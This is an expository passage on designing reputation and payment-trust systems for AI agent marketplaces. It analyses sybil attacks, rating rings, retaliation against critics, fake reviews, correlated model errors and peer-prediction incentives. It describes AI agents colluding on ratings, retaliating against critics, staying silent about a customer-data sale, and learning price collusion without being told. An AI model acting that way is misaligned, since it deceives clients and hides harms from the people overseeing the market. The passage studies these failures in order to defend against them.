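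Another approach measures how much trust can flow from the anchor to an agent. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to payments between agents, using the buyer's own payment history as the anchor.

Suppose the café owner's agent has paid a payroll agent $20 over the last 90 days and now needs a bookkeeper. A bakery's agent has paid the same payroll agent $25 and a bookkeeping agent $30. A florist's agent has paid the payroll agent $30 and the bookkeeping agent $10. Each sum is the capacity of a pipe, and trust flows through the pipes from the café to the payroll agent, then to the bakery or the florist, and then to the bookkeeping agent. The bakery route can carry 25 and the florist route can carry 10, but all the trust has to leave the café through a pipe with a capacity of 20. The bookkeeping agent's score is the maximum flow, which is 20.

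Now a dishonest competitor opens 1,000 wallets and has each of them pay it $1,000, sending the same money round in circles. Its score stays at zero because none of those wallets has paid the payroll agent, so no pipe leads to them from the café. To raise the score to 20, the wallets have to pay the payroll agent $20 between them. No amount of spending will raise it further, and the $20 goes to a business the competitor doesn't own.

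This works because the maximum flow through a network equals the smallest total capacity of any set of pipes whose removal would separate the source from the target (the max-flow min-cut theorem). Everything the competitor builds lies behind the pipes from the payroll agent to the competitor's wallets, so those pipes limit its score, no matter how many wallets or circular payments it adds.

### Score, rank and total

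Protecting an agent's score from fakes doesn't always protect its rank. Suppose the café's agent trusts a dishonest bookkeeper up to 5 and an honest one up to 2, and the dishonest bookkeeper has vouched for the honest one up to 4. The maximum flow to the honest bookkeeper is 2 + 4 = 6, against 5 for the dishonest one. If the dishonest bookkeeper withdraws its endorsement, its own score stays at 5 but the honest one's drops to 2, so the dishonest bookkeeper moves into first place. ERC-8004 lets raters withdraw feedback, so a scorer that computed maximum flow from that feedback would be open to this attack. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes maximum flow as protecting both score and rank, but this holds only for attacks that add identities and links without removing any.

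They also identify a weakness that matters more for agents, which is that maximum flow doesn't limit how many fake identities can have the attacker's score. It only prevents each fake from scoring higher than the attacker. An attacker with a score of 5 can create 1,000 fakes that each score 5. If clients give a small job to any agent that scores at least 5, the attacker gets 1,000 jobs from one honest record.

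Sven Seuken and David Parkes earlier gave an argument for why this is hard to avoid. Suppose an agent that has done real work for the café reports that it received good work from a stranger. The café's agent should give the stranger some credit, or recommendations would be pointless. But the reporting agent could invent a stranger and make the same report. The café's agent can't tell the two cases apart, so it gives the invented stranger the same credit.

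Seuken and Parkes concluded that any such system that meets three plausible requirements allows attacks with unlimited benefit relative to the work put in. Stannat and colleagues replied that this leaves out the real work the attacker must do first, and they report that Seuken and Parkes agreed. Once that work is counted, the benefit is unlimited only if the attacker can keep increasing their total credit by adding fakes without doing more real work, which maximum flow allows.

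### What it costs to fool a payment-based score

The plain flow score is hard to manipulate but often gives different providers the same score. Any provider that can absorb the café's full $20 scores 20, and in tests by Ramji and colleagues, such ties affected 78% of buyers. They therefore designed two looser versions. The first lets each fellow customer use the café's $20 separately, so the bakery contributes 20 and the florist 10, for a score of 30. The second, the amplified score, multiplies the café's $20 by the number of fellow customers and lets them share the resulting $40. The bakery then contributes 25 and the florist 10, for a score of 35.

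They prove that in all three versions a fake provider's score is at most

m = the total that the attacker's wallets have paid to the buyer's known providers,

regardless of how many wallets the attacker has. (A known provider is one that the buyer has already paid.) To match the bookkeeping agent's amplified score of 35, an attacker has to spend at least $35 with the payroll agent.

Ramji and colleagues at Circle, which issues USDC, tested the scores on 157 days of x402 data, covering 66 million payments on 16 blockchains. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. They calculated scores from the 90 days up to June 21, 2026, then examined 813 buyers that paid a provider they had not paid before in the following 30 days. They checked whether each score had ranked that provider first among an average of 381 candidates. They also calculated the cheapest way for an attacker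 to rank its own provider first for all 813 buyers.

| Scoring rule | Buyer's actual choice ranked first | Cost of first place with all 813 buyers | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of fellow customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Fellow customers' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Plain flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

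The amplified score predicts buyers' choices about as well as counting fellow customers does, and first place with every buyer costs 23 times as much. That cost, $8,259, is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the 90 days. It is the study's most impressive figure, but it is for an unusually ambitious attack. A place in every buyer's top five costs $1,661, or 4% of the buyers' spending. First place with the largest buyer alone costs $291, or 2.3% of the $12,612 that buyer had spent. If the buyer spent the same amount over the next 90 days and a twentieth of it went to the attacker, the attacker would take in about $630.

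In some ways the true cost is lower. The calculation treats money paid to known providers as lost, but the attacker gets their services in return and may have a use for them. The limit also applies to each provider separately, the weakness Stannat and colleagues identified. Once the attacker's wallets have paid the payroll agent $35, they can make circular payments to ten fake bookkeepers instead of one, and all ten will score 35.

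The theorem also assumes that the attacker controls none of the buyer's known providers. If the dishonest bookkeeper's operator also runs the payroll agent, it can pay the payroll agent from its own wallets and keep the money. Two fake wallets would then be enough to raise the dishonest bookkeeper's amplified score to 40, above the honest bookkeeper's 35. The four payments required would cost about seven cents in fees, at the average Ramji and colleagues use. The plain flow score would still stop at 20, so the amplified score, which predicts best, also fails worst when a known provider is dishonest. An operator can become a known provider by selling the café one honest service or by buying the name of a provider the café already uses. The payment graph doesn't show who owns the payroll agent, so somebody has to check this outside the network.

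The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker's provider. It therefore covers an agent whose customers are all fake, but not one that does 140 small jobs well in order to rob a large client, because that agent's real customers raise its score for free.

A payment also doesn't show that the buyer was satisfied. If the bookkeeping agent cheated the florist, the florist's $10 still counts in the agent's favour. Repeat business would be better evidence, and the scores predicted choices best when they counted on how many different days a buyer had paid a provider. But about half of the buyer-provider pairs in the data had only one payment.

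The test data may also contain fakes. Ramji and colleagues removed payments that an address made to itself, but a payment between two wallets with the same owner looks like any other. Ling and colleagues found that people can easily manufacture x402 payments, so some of the 813 buyers may not have been real customers.

### Capping the money at risk

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses the same mathematics to limit payments instead of scores. Each agent extends a certain amount of trust to others, in dollars or another currency. A payment goes through only if the paths of trust from the payer to the recipient have enough unused capacity to cover it. The system then reserves that capacity until the payer gives feedback, so the same trust can't support two payments at once. This fixes the problem of the 1,000 fakes that all draw on one honest record.

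If the payer is satisfied, the reserved capacity becomes available again, and the payer's direct trust in the recipient grows by the amount of the payment. If the payer complains, the capacity is permanently lost. If the payer doesn't respond by a deadline, the capacity becomes available again, but trust doesn't grow.

Let F be the most that honest agents can lose at a given moment in payments to dishonest ones, and let C be the total trust that honest agents extend directly to dishonest ones. The theorem is

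F ≤ C.

In Zhang and colleagues' example, two links lead from honest agents to a dishonest one, each with a capacity of 10. The dishonest agent creates four fake identities and gives the links among them capacities of 1,000. Honest agents can still lose at most 20, because every payment to a fake identity has to pass through one of those two links.

This is a guarantee in the strict sense, because it holds however many identities the dishonest agents create and however closely they work together, as long as the blockchain is secure and the TrustRoots, the agents from which trust first spreads, are honest. A new provider can buy its first trust from a TrustRoot for a non-refundable fee equal to the trust it gets, so fake newcomers can't initially steal more than they have paid. But someone has to choose the TrustRoots. If the agents in the network chose them, a dishonest group could appoint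 its own members, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

Zhang and colleagues attached up to 10,000 fake identities to their test networks, and exposure stayed at the cap. Under two simpler rules, which based spending limits on the number or value of good reviews, exposure grew 10,000-fold. The theorem already implies that the cap will hold, so the test mainly shows that the software works as intended.

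Nobody can calculate C without knowing which agents are dishonest, but the café owner can more easily find a limit for herself. Apart from a special procedure for a new agent's first payments, every payment her agent makes has to use trust that it extends to someone, so its payments awaiting feedback can't add up to more than all the trust it extends. But that total rises each time the agent reports that it is satisfied. If her agent gives the bookkeeper good reviews for ten $50 jobs, it will have extended $500 more trust, and the bookkeeper can then take a $500 payment and do no work in return.

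The cap also limits losses at any one moment, not over time, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If clients don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the capacity is freed and the dishonest agent can take the same amount again. The tax office may take two years to find the error in the café's books, and by then her agent will have reported that it was satisfied.

The guarantee also has a drawback, because it works by refusing payments. On a network of 1,055 participants that Zhang and colleagues built from Ethereum transactions, 44% of attempted payments were impossible because the payer and recipient didn't have enough trust between them. The system allowed 50% of payments with its loosest limits on routes and only 13% with its tightest. In simulated networks with more links, it allowed nearly all payments. Approving a typical payment costs between 4 and 21 cents, which is reasonable for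 a bookkeeping job but not for the one-cent payments typical of x402.

Dishonest buyers can abuse the system too, by paying honest sellers and then complaining, which destroys trust between honest agents. Zhang and colleagues prove that this damage is limited. For example, if paths have at most six links, each dollar that dishonest buyers pay honest agents can destroy at most $5 of trust.

### People outside the payment graph

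A flow-based score limits how easily an attacker can look popular, and a payment cap limits how much clients can lose in fees. Neither limits what the bookkeeping agent can do with the access its job gives it. If the café owner pays the agent $20, the cap covers only that fee, but the agent can also reach the $20,000 in her bank account. A transfer limit at the bank would protect that money regardless of the payment graph.

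Her customers are not in the graph, because they have never paid or hired an agent in the network. If the bookkeeping agent sells their names and addresses, no capacity or score falls. The sale could even raise the agent's amplified score with the café. If the data broker that buys the list pays through x402 and is also a customer of the payroll agent, its payment would count as a recommendation from a fellow customer.

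The formula could account for the customers' losses if a trusted party entered them. For example, a consumer agency might investigate complaints from people outside the network and instruct the TrustRoots to stop extending trust to offenders. But trust also spreads from one satisfied client to the next, so an established agent would keep most of its business unless the agency's findings could reduce trust throughout the network. The network's designers would have to give the agency that power, and the agency would have to check each complaint, since people can file complaints under fake identities too.

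## Rating rings among genuine agents

Suppose a registry has solved the problem of fake identities, so that every agent on it belongs to a different verified operator. The bookkeeping agent's 140 ratings come from 11 other agents that do related work, such as payroll, invoicing and tax filing. The 12 agents hire one another for small, real jobs, and after each round every member rates every other member close to 100. Thirteen rounds give each member more than 140 ratings. The café owner's agent can confirm that the raters are distinct and that money changed hands, but neither fact shows whether the bookkeeping is any good.

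A rating ring is a group of genuine, distinct agents that coordinate their ratings for mutual benefit. Identity checks don't stop it, because no member is faking its identity.

### Exchanged praise

Praise costs almost nothing to give and brings in business. Let c be the cost of posting a rating and g the extra profit that a good rating earns for the agent that gets it. A member that stops praising the others saves c but loses their praise in return. Zhu and colleagues' agents faced the same choice about helping one another, so the same condition applies, and staying in the ring pays if

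δ ≥ c/g,

where δ is again the discount factor. If a rating costs 0.27 cents to post, the median on Base, and a good one is worth ten cents, δ only has to be 0.027. Even an agent that barely values future income would stay. Agents patient enough to cooperate honestly are therefore also patient enough to collude.

A public ledger makes a rating ring easier to run, since each member can see whether the others have posted the praise they promised. Rings are less stable among direct competitors, because they lose business by praising each other. A bookkeeping agent and a payroll agent don't compete, so they can trade praise without that loss.

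People on eBay exchanged praise without organising anything. Until 2007, buyers and sellers rated each other as positive, neutral or negative, and each rating appeared on the site immediately. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, studied 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. About 70% of traders left feedback. Both sides left it in 64% of transactions, compared with the 49% expected if they had decided independently. Sellers rated the buyer 87% of the time if the buyer had already rated them, and 51% of the time if not. Some sellers told buyers that they would leave feedback after receiving it. This reciprocity was useful because it got satisfactory trades onto the record, but it also gave traders a reason to praise each other that had nothing to do with the goods.

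Money can replace the returned favour. For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, and followed about 1,500 of the products. Recruits bought a product at full price, and the seller refunded them only after they posted a five-star review, which gave them a reason to post it. For about 15% of the products, sellers also paid a commission, averaging $6.24. The reviewers were real people who had bought the products, so Amazon labelled their reviews as verified.

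Buying reviews pays off sooner for worse products. If an item sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, one bought review costs the seller about $19.40, including the item, sales tax and fees. Each extra sale brings in $8, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 extra sales. A better item that costs $20 to make needs 8.1. Ratings for software cost even less. If a bookkeeping job uses ten cents' worth of computing, an agent can refund the client's fee in exchange for a score of 100, and one extra job at the usual $2 profit pays for about 19 such ratings. A program on the blockchain could hold the refund and release it when the rating appears, so the agent and client wouldn't have to trust each other.

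He and colleagues found that the number of new reviews a week roughly doubled when a campaign began. To isolate the effect on sales, they used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020. Sellers who happened to recruit reviewers around that time got little benefit, and their products did significantly worse in the sales rankings than those of sellers who recruited at other times. After campaigns ended, the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products, which suggests that buyers had been misled about quality. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of these products, but it took more than 100 days on average, and half of the campaigns lasted six days or less.

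### Retaliation against critics

A ring can also protect its scores by punishing anyone who complains. The punisher gains if the threat keeps later critics quiet. Even a modest threat can work, because the critic alone suffers the punishment while other clients benefit from the warning.

The timing of eBay ratings fits this explanation. When both sides left a neutral, negative or later withdrawn rating, the seller rated second more than 85% of the time. The correlation between the two sides' ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. Retaliation also gave sellers something to bargain with, because eBay would remove ratings if both sides agreed to withdraw them. Bolton and colleagues put retaliatory ratings at less than 1.2% of mutual feedback, but this understates the effect of retaliation, since sellers rarely have to carry out a threat that works.

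A ring of agents could threaten a critic with more retaliation than an eBay seller could. On eBay, only the other party to the sale could retaliate, but ERC-8004 lets any wallet rate any agent, so all 12 members of the ring could rate a critic zero for about three cents in total. The café owner's agent only buys services, so it has no score for them to damage. Agents that also sell are more exposed, and on eBay about 65% of traders had been both buyers and sellers.

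### Changing who sees ratings, and when

Retaliation depends on seeing the critic's rating first. Bolton and colleagues compared two ways to prevent it. A blind system hides each side's rating from the other until both have submitted one or a deadline has passed. A one-sided system lets buyers add a separate rating of the seller that the seller can't answer.

They tested both with 192 students who traded for 60 rounds. Sellers received payment first and then chose the quality of the goods, from 0% to 100%. Buyers had no way to cheat, so any negative rating of a buyer had to be retaliation or spite. Under the old eBay rules, a seller with a feedback score of 10 had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality, compared with about 80% under either new system. The one-sided ratings also increased the gains from trade by 27%. The blind system increased them by 16%, which could have been due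 to chance, and it cut the share of sellers who left feedback from about 60% to 34%.

RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for work, switched to blind ratings in 2005, so neither side could see the other's rating before submitting its own. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, although programmers also received less feedback.

eBay chose the one-sided design in 2007. Buyers could now rate sellers on four points, and sellers saw only averages, and only after at least ten ratings. Some buyers used the new ratings to hide their criticism. Of those who gave a seller the lowest detailed marks, about 15% still left a positive public rating. Sellers gave a negative rating to 0.4% of these buyers, compared with 47% of the buyers who criticised them openly.

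An agent registry would have trouble copying this, because software can work out a single rating from a change in the average. If ten ratings average 4.80 and the next job lowers the average to 4.45, the new client gave a 1. The registry would have to release ratings in batches, and someone would have to keep them secret until then. If a ring member keeps them, the critics have no protection. A blind system is easier to build on a public blockchain, since each side can post a cryptographic fingerprint of its rating and reveal the rating later. But a cheat can delay its own rating and keep taking new clients until the deadline.

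### Silence about a harm

Suppose the bookkeeping agent sells the café's customer list to a marketing agent through a broker agent, and the payroll agent notices. The broker and the marketing agent both made money from the sale and would incriminate themselves by reporting it. The payroll agent did nothing wrong, but if it speaks up, it will lose work and praise from the ring and may face retaliation. The customers would benefit from a report but have nothing to offer the agent that makes it. Each agent therefore does best by staying silent, and they don't need to plan this together.

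Competition authorities break this kind of silence by offering immunity to the first cartel member that confesses. A registry could do the same if whoever grants the immunity is outside the ring and can impose a penalty severe enough that members would confess to avoid it.

The eBay data suggest that many dissatisfied buyers don't report it. Chrysanthos Dellarocas and Charles Wood, cited by Bolton and colleagues, estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions. Yet in samples from the US and Germany, less than 2% of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or withdrawn. On MercadoLivre, a Brazilian site with blind ratings, the figure was 18.7%. Brazilian buyers may have had more to complain about, so the comparison doesn't prove that blind ratings made the difference.

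Fear is only part of the explanation. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels suggest in a later overview, *Engineering cooperation*, that people also go easy on a trader when they aren't sure who was at fault. Agents trained to be agreeable might do the same, as RepuNet's mostly positive gossip hints, and hiding the raters' names would not fix that.

### Coordination without instructions

This section has so far assumed that the ring's members have some understanding with one another, but agents may not need one to form a ring. Reid and colleagues use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying that the agents intend anything.

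The best evidence that agents can collude without being told to comes from pricing. In 2020 Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published simulations of pricing programs that learned by trial and error. The programs couldn't communicate and had no instructions to collude, but they settled on prices well above the competitive level. They also learned to punish undercutting. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut prices too, and the two then gradually returned to the high price. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that agents running on GPT-4 also reached high prices without being told to collude, and that seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

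Rating systems share some features with pricing. The same agents meet repeatedly, each can see what the others did, and retaliation is easy. An agent told only to maximise its operator's long-run profit might discover that others tend to return generous ratings. But a pricing program sees the effect of a price on its profit immediately, while the benefit of giving a good rating comes later and is harder to trace. Rating rings may therefore be harder to learn by trial and error, though a language model could also work out the strategy by reasoning.

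### What a hundred matching opinions are worth

Agents can also agree without any strategy if they run on the same model, and Tomašev and colleagues note that agents in a network may be copies of a single base model. If a hundred copies inspect the same accounts, they may all overlook the same error.

Suppose each rating contains a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ. The average of n ratings then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The number of fully independent raters that would give an equally precise average is

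n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 100 raters and ρ = 0.5, the effective number of independent raters is 100/50.5, or about two. Another 900 raters would add almost nothing, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. Even with ρ = 0.1, 100 raters count as only about nine independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72% of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. People disagree about many of the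 items, so some of these "errors" are debatable.

Legal questions are closer to a bookkeeper's work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. A scoring formula that uses the median, as Xiong and colleagues recommend, would also ignore the one rater who noticed a problem.

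Better models may not help. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. On one leaderboard, two models that both missed a question gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers.

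A registry could require raters to use models from different families, but the benefit might be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept a false claim. If they do so separately at rates p₁ and p₂, the rate at which both do is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each miss 10% of errors, they both miss the same error 1% of the time when their misses are independent and 4.6% of the time when the correlation between their misses is 0.4. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activity. The models' individual error rates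 mattered about as much as their similarity.

All these tests gave the models identical questions, whereas the bookkeeping agent's clients rate different jobs. Their rating errors will be less correlated if the jobs have little in common. But if the bookkeeper misclassifies the same expense for every café, and the clients' agents run on a model that hasn't learned the rule for classifying it, none of the 140 honest ratings will reflect the mistake.

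Correlation also makes it more likely that no agent reports a harm. Suppose ten agents learn of a harm and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is about 3%. If they are copies that always reach the same decision, the chance is 70%.

A scorer can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. It can ask each rater whether the March accounts balance and, separately, whether they fail to balance. A rater that says yes to both must have given one wrong answer. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that these contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers. The models answered consistently on the rest, so finding those errors requires someone who knows the right answers.

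### Finding rings in the ratings

Rings leave traces because sellers who buy reviews draw on a limited pool of willing reviewers, so their products share more reviewers than other products do. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, trained a program to look for this overlap, using Amazon products whose sellers they had seen recruiting reviewers on Facebook. On products it hadn't seen before, the program caught 80% of the review buyers and wrongly flagged 16% of the others. A version that relied on the text of the reviews caught 56% and wrongly flagged 7%. Text is also easier to disguise than shared reviewers, especially for a language model.

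A 16% false-alarm rate is a serious problem if rings are uncommon. If 50 of 1,000 agents belonged to rings, the program would flag about 40 of them and about 153 of the 950 honest agents. Nearly four in five of the flagged agents would be honest.

*Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (2026) found that outsiders can do this kind of detection without Amazon's private data. Its method recovered 92% of reviewers known to have been recruited, and 87 of its 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews were for products seen in recruitment campaigns. It places nearly one in five of Amazon's five-star reviews within networks that look coordinated, though these networks can also include honest reviews. Regulators and journalists could monitor an open agent registry in the same way.

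Rating rings will probably be harder to detect among agents. An Amazon product normally draws its reviewers from millions of customers, so two products rarely share many reviewers. A specialised agent market might have only 50 clients and five good providers, so the providers would share almost all their reviewers even if every rating were honest. The scores would also be similar if the providers were good, and the comments would read alike if the clients ran on the same model.

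The same confusion can suppress complaints. Suppose a faulty update to the bookkeeping agent wipes 20 clients' records, and within the hour their agents all rate it zero in nearly identical words. An organised attack would look the same, so a scorer that discounts suspicious clusters would discount accurate reports of a serious failure. No formula based only on the ratings can distinguish an honest group from a ring that posts the same entries, so someone has to check whether the records are gone.

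Penalties for suspicious patterns also give agents a way to frame a rival. He and colleagues warn that if Amazon banned sellers for buying reviews, some sellers might buy reviews for their competitors. They suggest showing suspected products lower in search results instead, which would do less damage when the suspicion is wrong. Framing a competitor on Amazon means paying for its product, whereas on ERC-8004 the ring could post many suspicious positive ratings for an honest bookkeeper for a few cents.

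Another approach is to stop agents from choosing whom they rate. Chishti and colleagues propose assigning verifiers at random and having others check their work independently. If a ring controls a fifth of a large pool of verifiers, the chance that three chosen at random all belong to it is 0.8%. That figure covers only deliberate collusion, and three honest verifiers running on the same model may still make the same mistake.

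None of these methods detects what the agents leave out of the ledger. If the broker, the marketing agent and the payroll agent never mention the customer list, there are no unusual ratings to analyse. The café's customers are the most likely to notice, when strangers start writing to them, and they need somewhere to complain that doesn't depend on the agents.

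## Paying raters for honesty without checking the facts

An agent that hires the bookkeeping agent has little reason to rate it honestly. Checking the books uses computing time, a warning helps only later clients, and a ring may offer a refund in exchange for a score of 100. A registry could outbid the ring by paying for honest ratings, but it would seem to need someone who has seen the books to tell which ratings are honest.

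Peer prediction pays each rater according to how its report relates to other raters' reports, without anyone checking those reports against the facts. If this worked whatever the agents did, they could keep an honest ledger by themselves, and humans could rely on ratings that no human had checked.

### How one rating helps predict another

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gave the method its name. The paper starts from the fact that one client's honest report about a bookkeeper helps predict another client's honest report. If one client finds an error, the bookkeeper is more likely to be careless, so the other client is more likely to find an error too.

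The obvious scheme, paying raters whenever their reports match, can punish honesty. Miller and colleagues give an example that fits bookkeepers. Half of all bookkeepers are careful and half are careless. Clients find the work fine 85% of the time if the bookkeeper is careful and 45% of the time if the bookkeeper is careless. A client that finds an error will conclude that its bookkeeper is probably careless. But because clients often find even careless bookkeepers' work fine, this client still expects a 54% chance that the next client will say "fine". If the registry pays for matches, the client will therefore say "fine" despite having found an error.

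Miller and colleagues pay raters for good forecasts instead of matching reports. The registry turns each report into a forecast of another rater's report. If one client says "fine", the registry forecasts a 71% chance that the other client will also say "fine". If the first client says "error", the forecast chance of "fine" is 54%. When the other report arrives, the registry scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their highest expected score when they state their real belief. One such formula is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened.

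The client that found an error believes that the chance of "fine" is 54%. Its expected score is

0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69 if it says "error", and

0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75 if it says "fine".

So it does better by telling the truth. A client that found the work fine also does better by saying so, scoring −0.60 instead of −0.67. The registry can add a fixed sum to every payment to offset the negative scores, and it can multiply the scores to make the advantage of honesty arbitrarily large. Raters don't need to do this arithmetic, as long as they trust the registry to do it correctly.

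Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, since each rater does best by being honest if the others are. The proof assumes that the bookkeeper's quality stays the same, that clients' errors are independent given that quality, and that everyone, including the registry, knows the percentages above. Miller and colleagues warn that sellers are harder to handle than products, because if a seller changes its quality strategically, one client's experience may no longer help predict the next client's. An operator changes quality in this way when it switches its bookkeeping agent to a cheaper model.

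Honesty is an equilibrium, but so is every client saying "fine" whatever it found, because no client gains by being the only one to tell the truth. Clients who all say "fine" each score ln 0.71, or −0.34, while honest clients average −0.63. If they all wanted as much money as possible, they would choose to say "fine" every time.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need for the registry to know the percentages. His method asks each rater for an answer and for a forecast of how the other raters will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the raters predicted on average. If 30% of clients report a padded bill and the average forecast was 10%, "padded" scores well even though most clients gave the other answer. An overcharged client usually thinks overcharging is more common than other clients do, so it expects "padded" to beat the average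 forecast and has no reason to side with the majority.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, point out that this method's guarantee requires a very large number of raters. They also note that the guarantee is only that honesty pays at least as well as the other equilibria, so several dishonest ones may pay just as much.

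### A worked example

A small example shows what later methods fixed and what they couldn't. Two raters check the same batch of bookkeeping jobs, half of which are faulty. Each rater judges a job correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

If the registry awards one point for each match, honest raters average 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 points per job, because they match when both are right and when both are wrong. Two raters who always say "fine" get 1 point per job.

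In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed subtracting the matches that would happen anyway. The registry looks at how often the two raters give the same report on the same job, and takes away how often one rater's report on one job matches the other's report on a different job:

score = P(same report, same job) − P(same report, different jobs).

| What both raters report | Match on the same job | Match on different jobs | Score |
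|---|---|---|---|
| What they found | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| "Fine" every time | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The opposite of what they found | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| "Fine" if the invoice number is odd, "faulty" if it is even | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Blind praise now earns nothing. The registry doesn't need figures for how common faults are or how accurate the raters are, though it does need a batch of similar jobs. Honesty is also an equilibrium. If one rater is honest, the other earns 0.18 by being honest, 0 by always saying "fine" and −0.18 by always saying the opposite of what it found.

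The payments also have to outweigh whatever raters can earn by lying. A rater that finds a fault and says "fine" cuts its chance of a match from 0.68 to 0.32. If the registry pays k dollars per point, the lie costs the rater 0.36k dollars on average. To beat a $2 refund from the bookkeeping agent, k has to be at least 5.56, and honest raters then earn an average of $1 per rating. Someone has to supply that dollar, which is half of what the bookkeeping agent makes on the job.

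Rare harms are much more expensive to uncover. Suppose the bookkeeper sells the customer list in 1% of jobs, and a rater who investigates detects a sale 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Two honest investigators score only about 0.013, a fourteenth of their score in the first example, because nearly all their matches are "no sale" reports that they could have made without looking. If an investigation costs ten cents, the registry has to pay at least $7.90 per point to make it worthwhile, compared with $0.56 in the first example. Peer prediction therefore gives raters the weakest incentive to look for rare harms, which clients are also the least likely to notice by themselves.

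### Raters who swap the labels

The third row of the table shows one of the two remaining problems. Raters who call every good job "faulty" and every faulty job "fine" match just as often as honest raters, so they earn the same 0.18. A client who trusts their ratings will therefore hire the worst bookkeeper on the list.

Kong and Schoenebeck proved that a better formula can't reliably solve this if its designer doesn't know what the raters expect to see. Their proof compares two markets that mirror each other. In the first, 90% of jobs look fine to a rater, and in the second, 90% look faulty. Honest raters in the first market will say "fine" nine times in ten, and so will raters who swap the labels in the second. Reports match in the same pattern within both groups, and raters in both have the same expectations about what the others will report. A formula that uses only the reports therefore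 pays both groups equally and gives them the same incentives. So if honesty is an equilibrium in every such market, swapping is too.

Nor can honesty always pay more than swapping. Let H₁ and S₁ be the earnings of honest and label-swapping raters in the first market, and H₂ and S₂ their earnings in the second. The mirror argument gives H₁ = S₂ and also H₂ = S₁. If honesty paid more in both markets, then

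H₁ > S₁ = H₂ > S₂ = H₁,

and H₁ would have to be greater than itself.

Kong and Schoenebeck assume that the raters share the same expectations and that the designer doesn't know them. A designer who knows them can do better. In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) found payments that make honesty more profitable than any other equilibrium when there are two possible reports and one is known to be more common. For example, if the registry knows that 90% of jobs are fine, it can tell the two mirrored markets apart. But if it gets that figure from past ratings, and the raters were already swapping labels, the estimate will be wrong in a way that hides the swap.

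Kong and Schoenebeck consider swapping unnatural and risky because everyone has to coordinate on it. They also designed a payment rule under which honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy, except swapping. Agents could coordinate on a swap with a single message, but it wouldn't earn them more than honesty, and clients would soon notice that the top-rated bookkeepers were terrible. Swapping is therefore an unlikely attack, and the proof is more useful for showing that the reports alone don't determine what they mean.

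### Raters who agree about something else

The strategy in the last row of the table is a more practical worry, because it pays better than honesty. Raters who go by the invoice number always match on the same job but only half the time on different jobs, so they score 0.5, nearly three times as much as honest raters, without opening the books. The subtraction fails to catch them because their reports vary from job to job, as real findings would. Going by the invoice number is also an equilibrium, since a rater whose partner does it does best by doing the same.

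Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, showed that this weakness affects more than one formula. They consider payment rules that use only the raters' reports, work for any group of three or more raters, and don't require the designer to know how the raters' observations are distributed. This covers nearly all the peer-prediction methods they survey. They drop the standard assumption that each rater observes only one thing about each job. For example, someone grading an essay can see its length and formatting at a glance, and a bookkeeper's clients can see whether the spreadsheet looks tidy.

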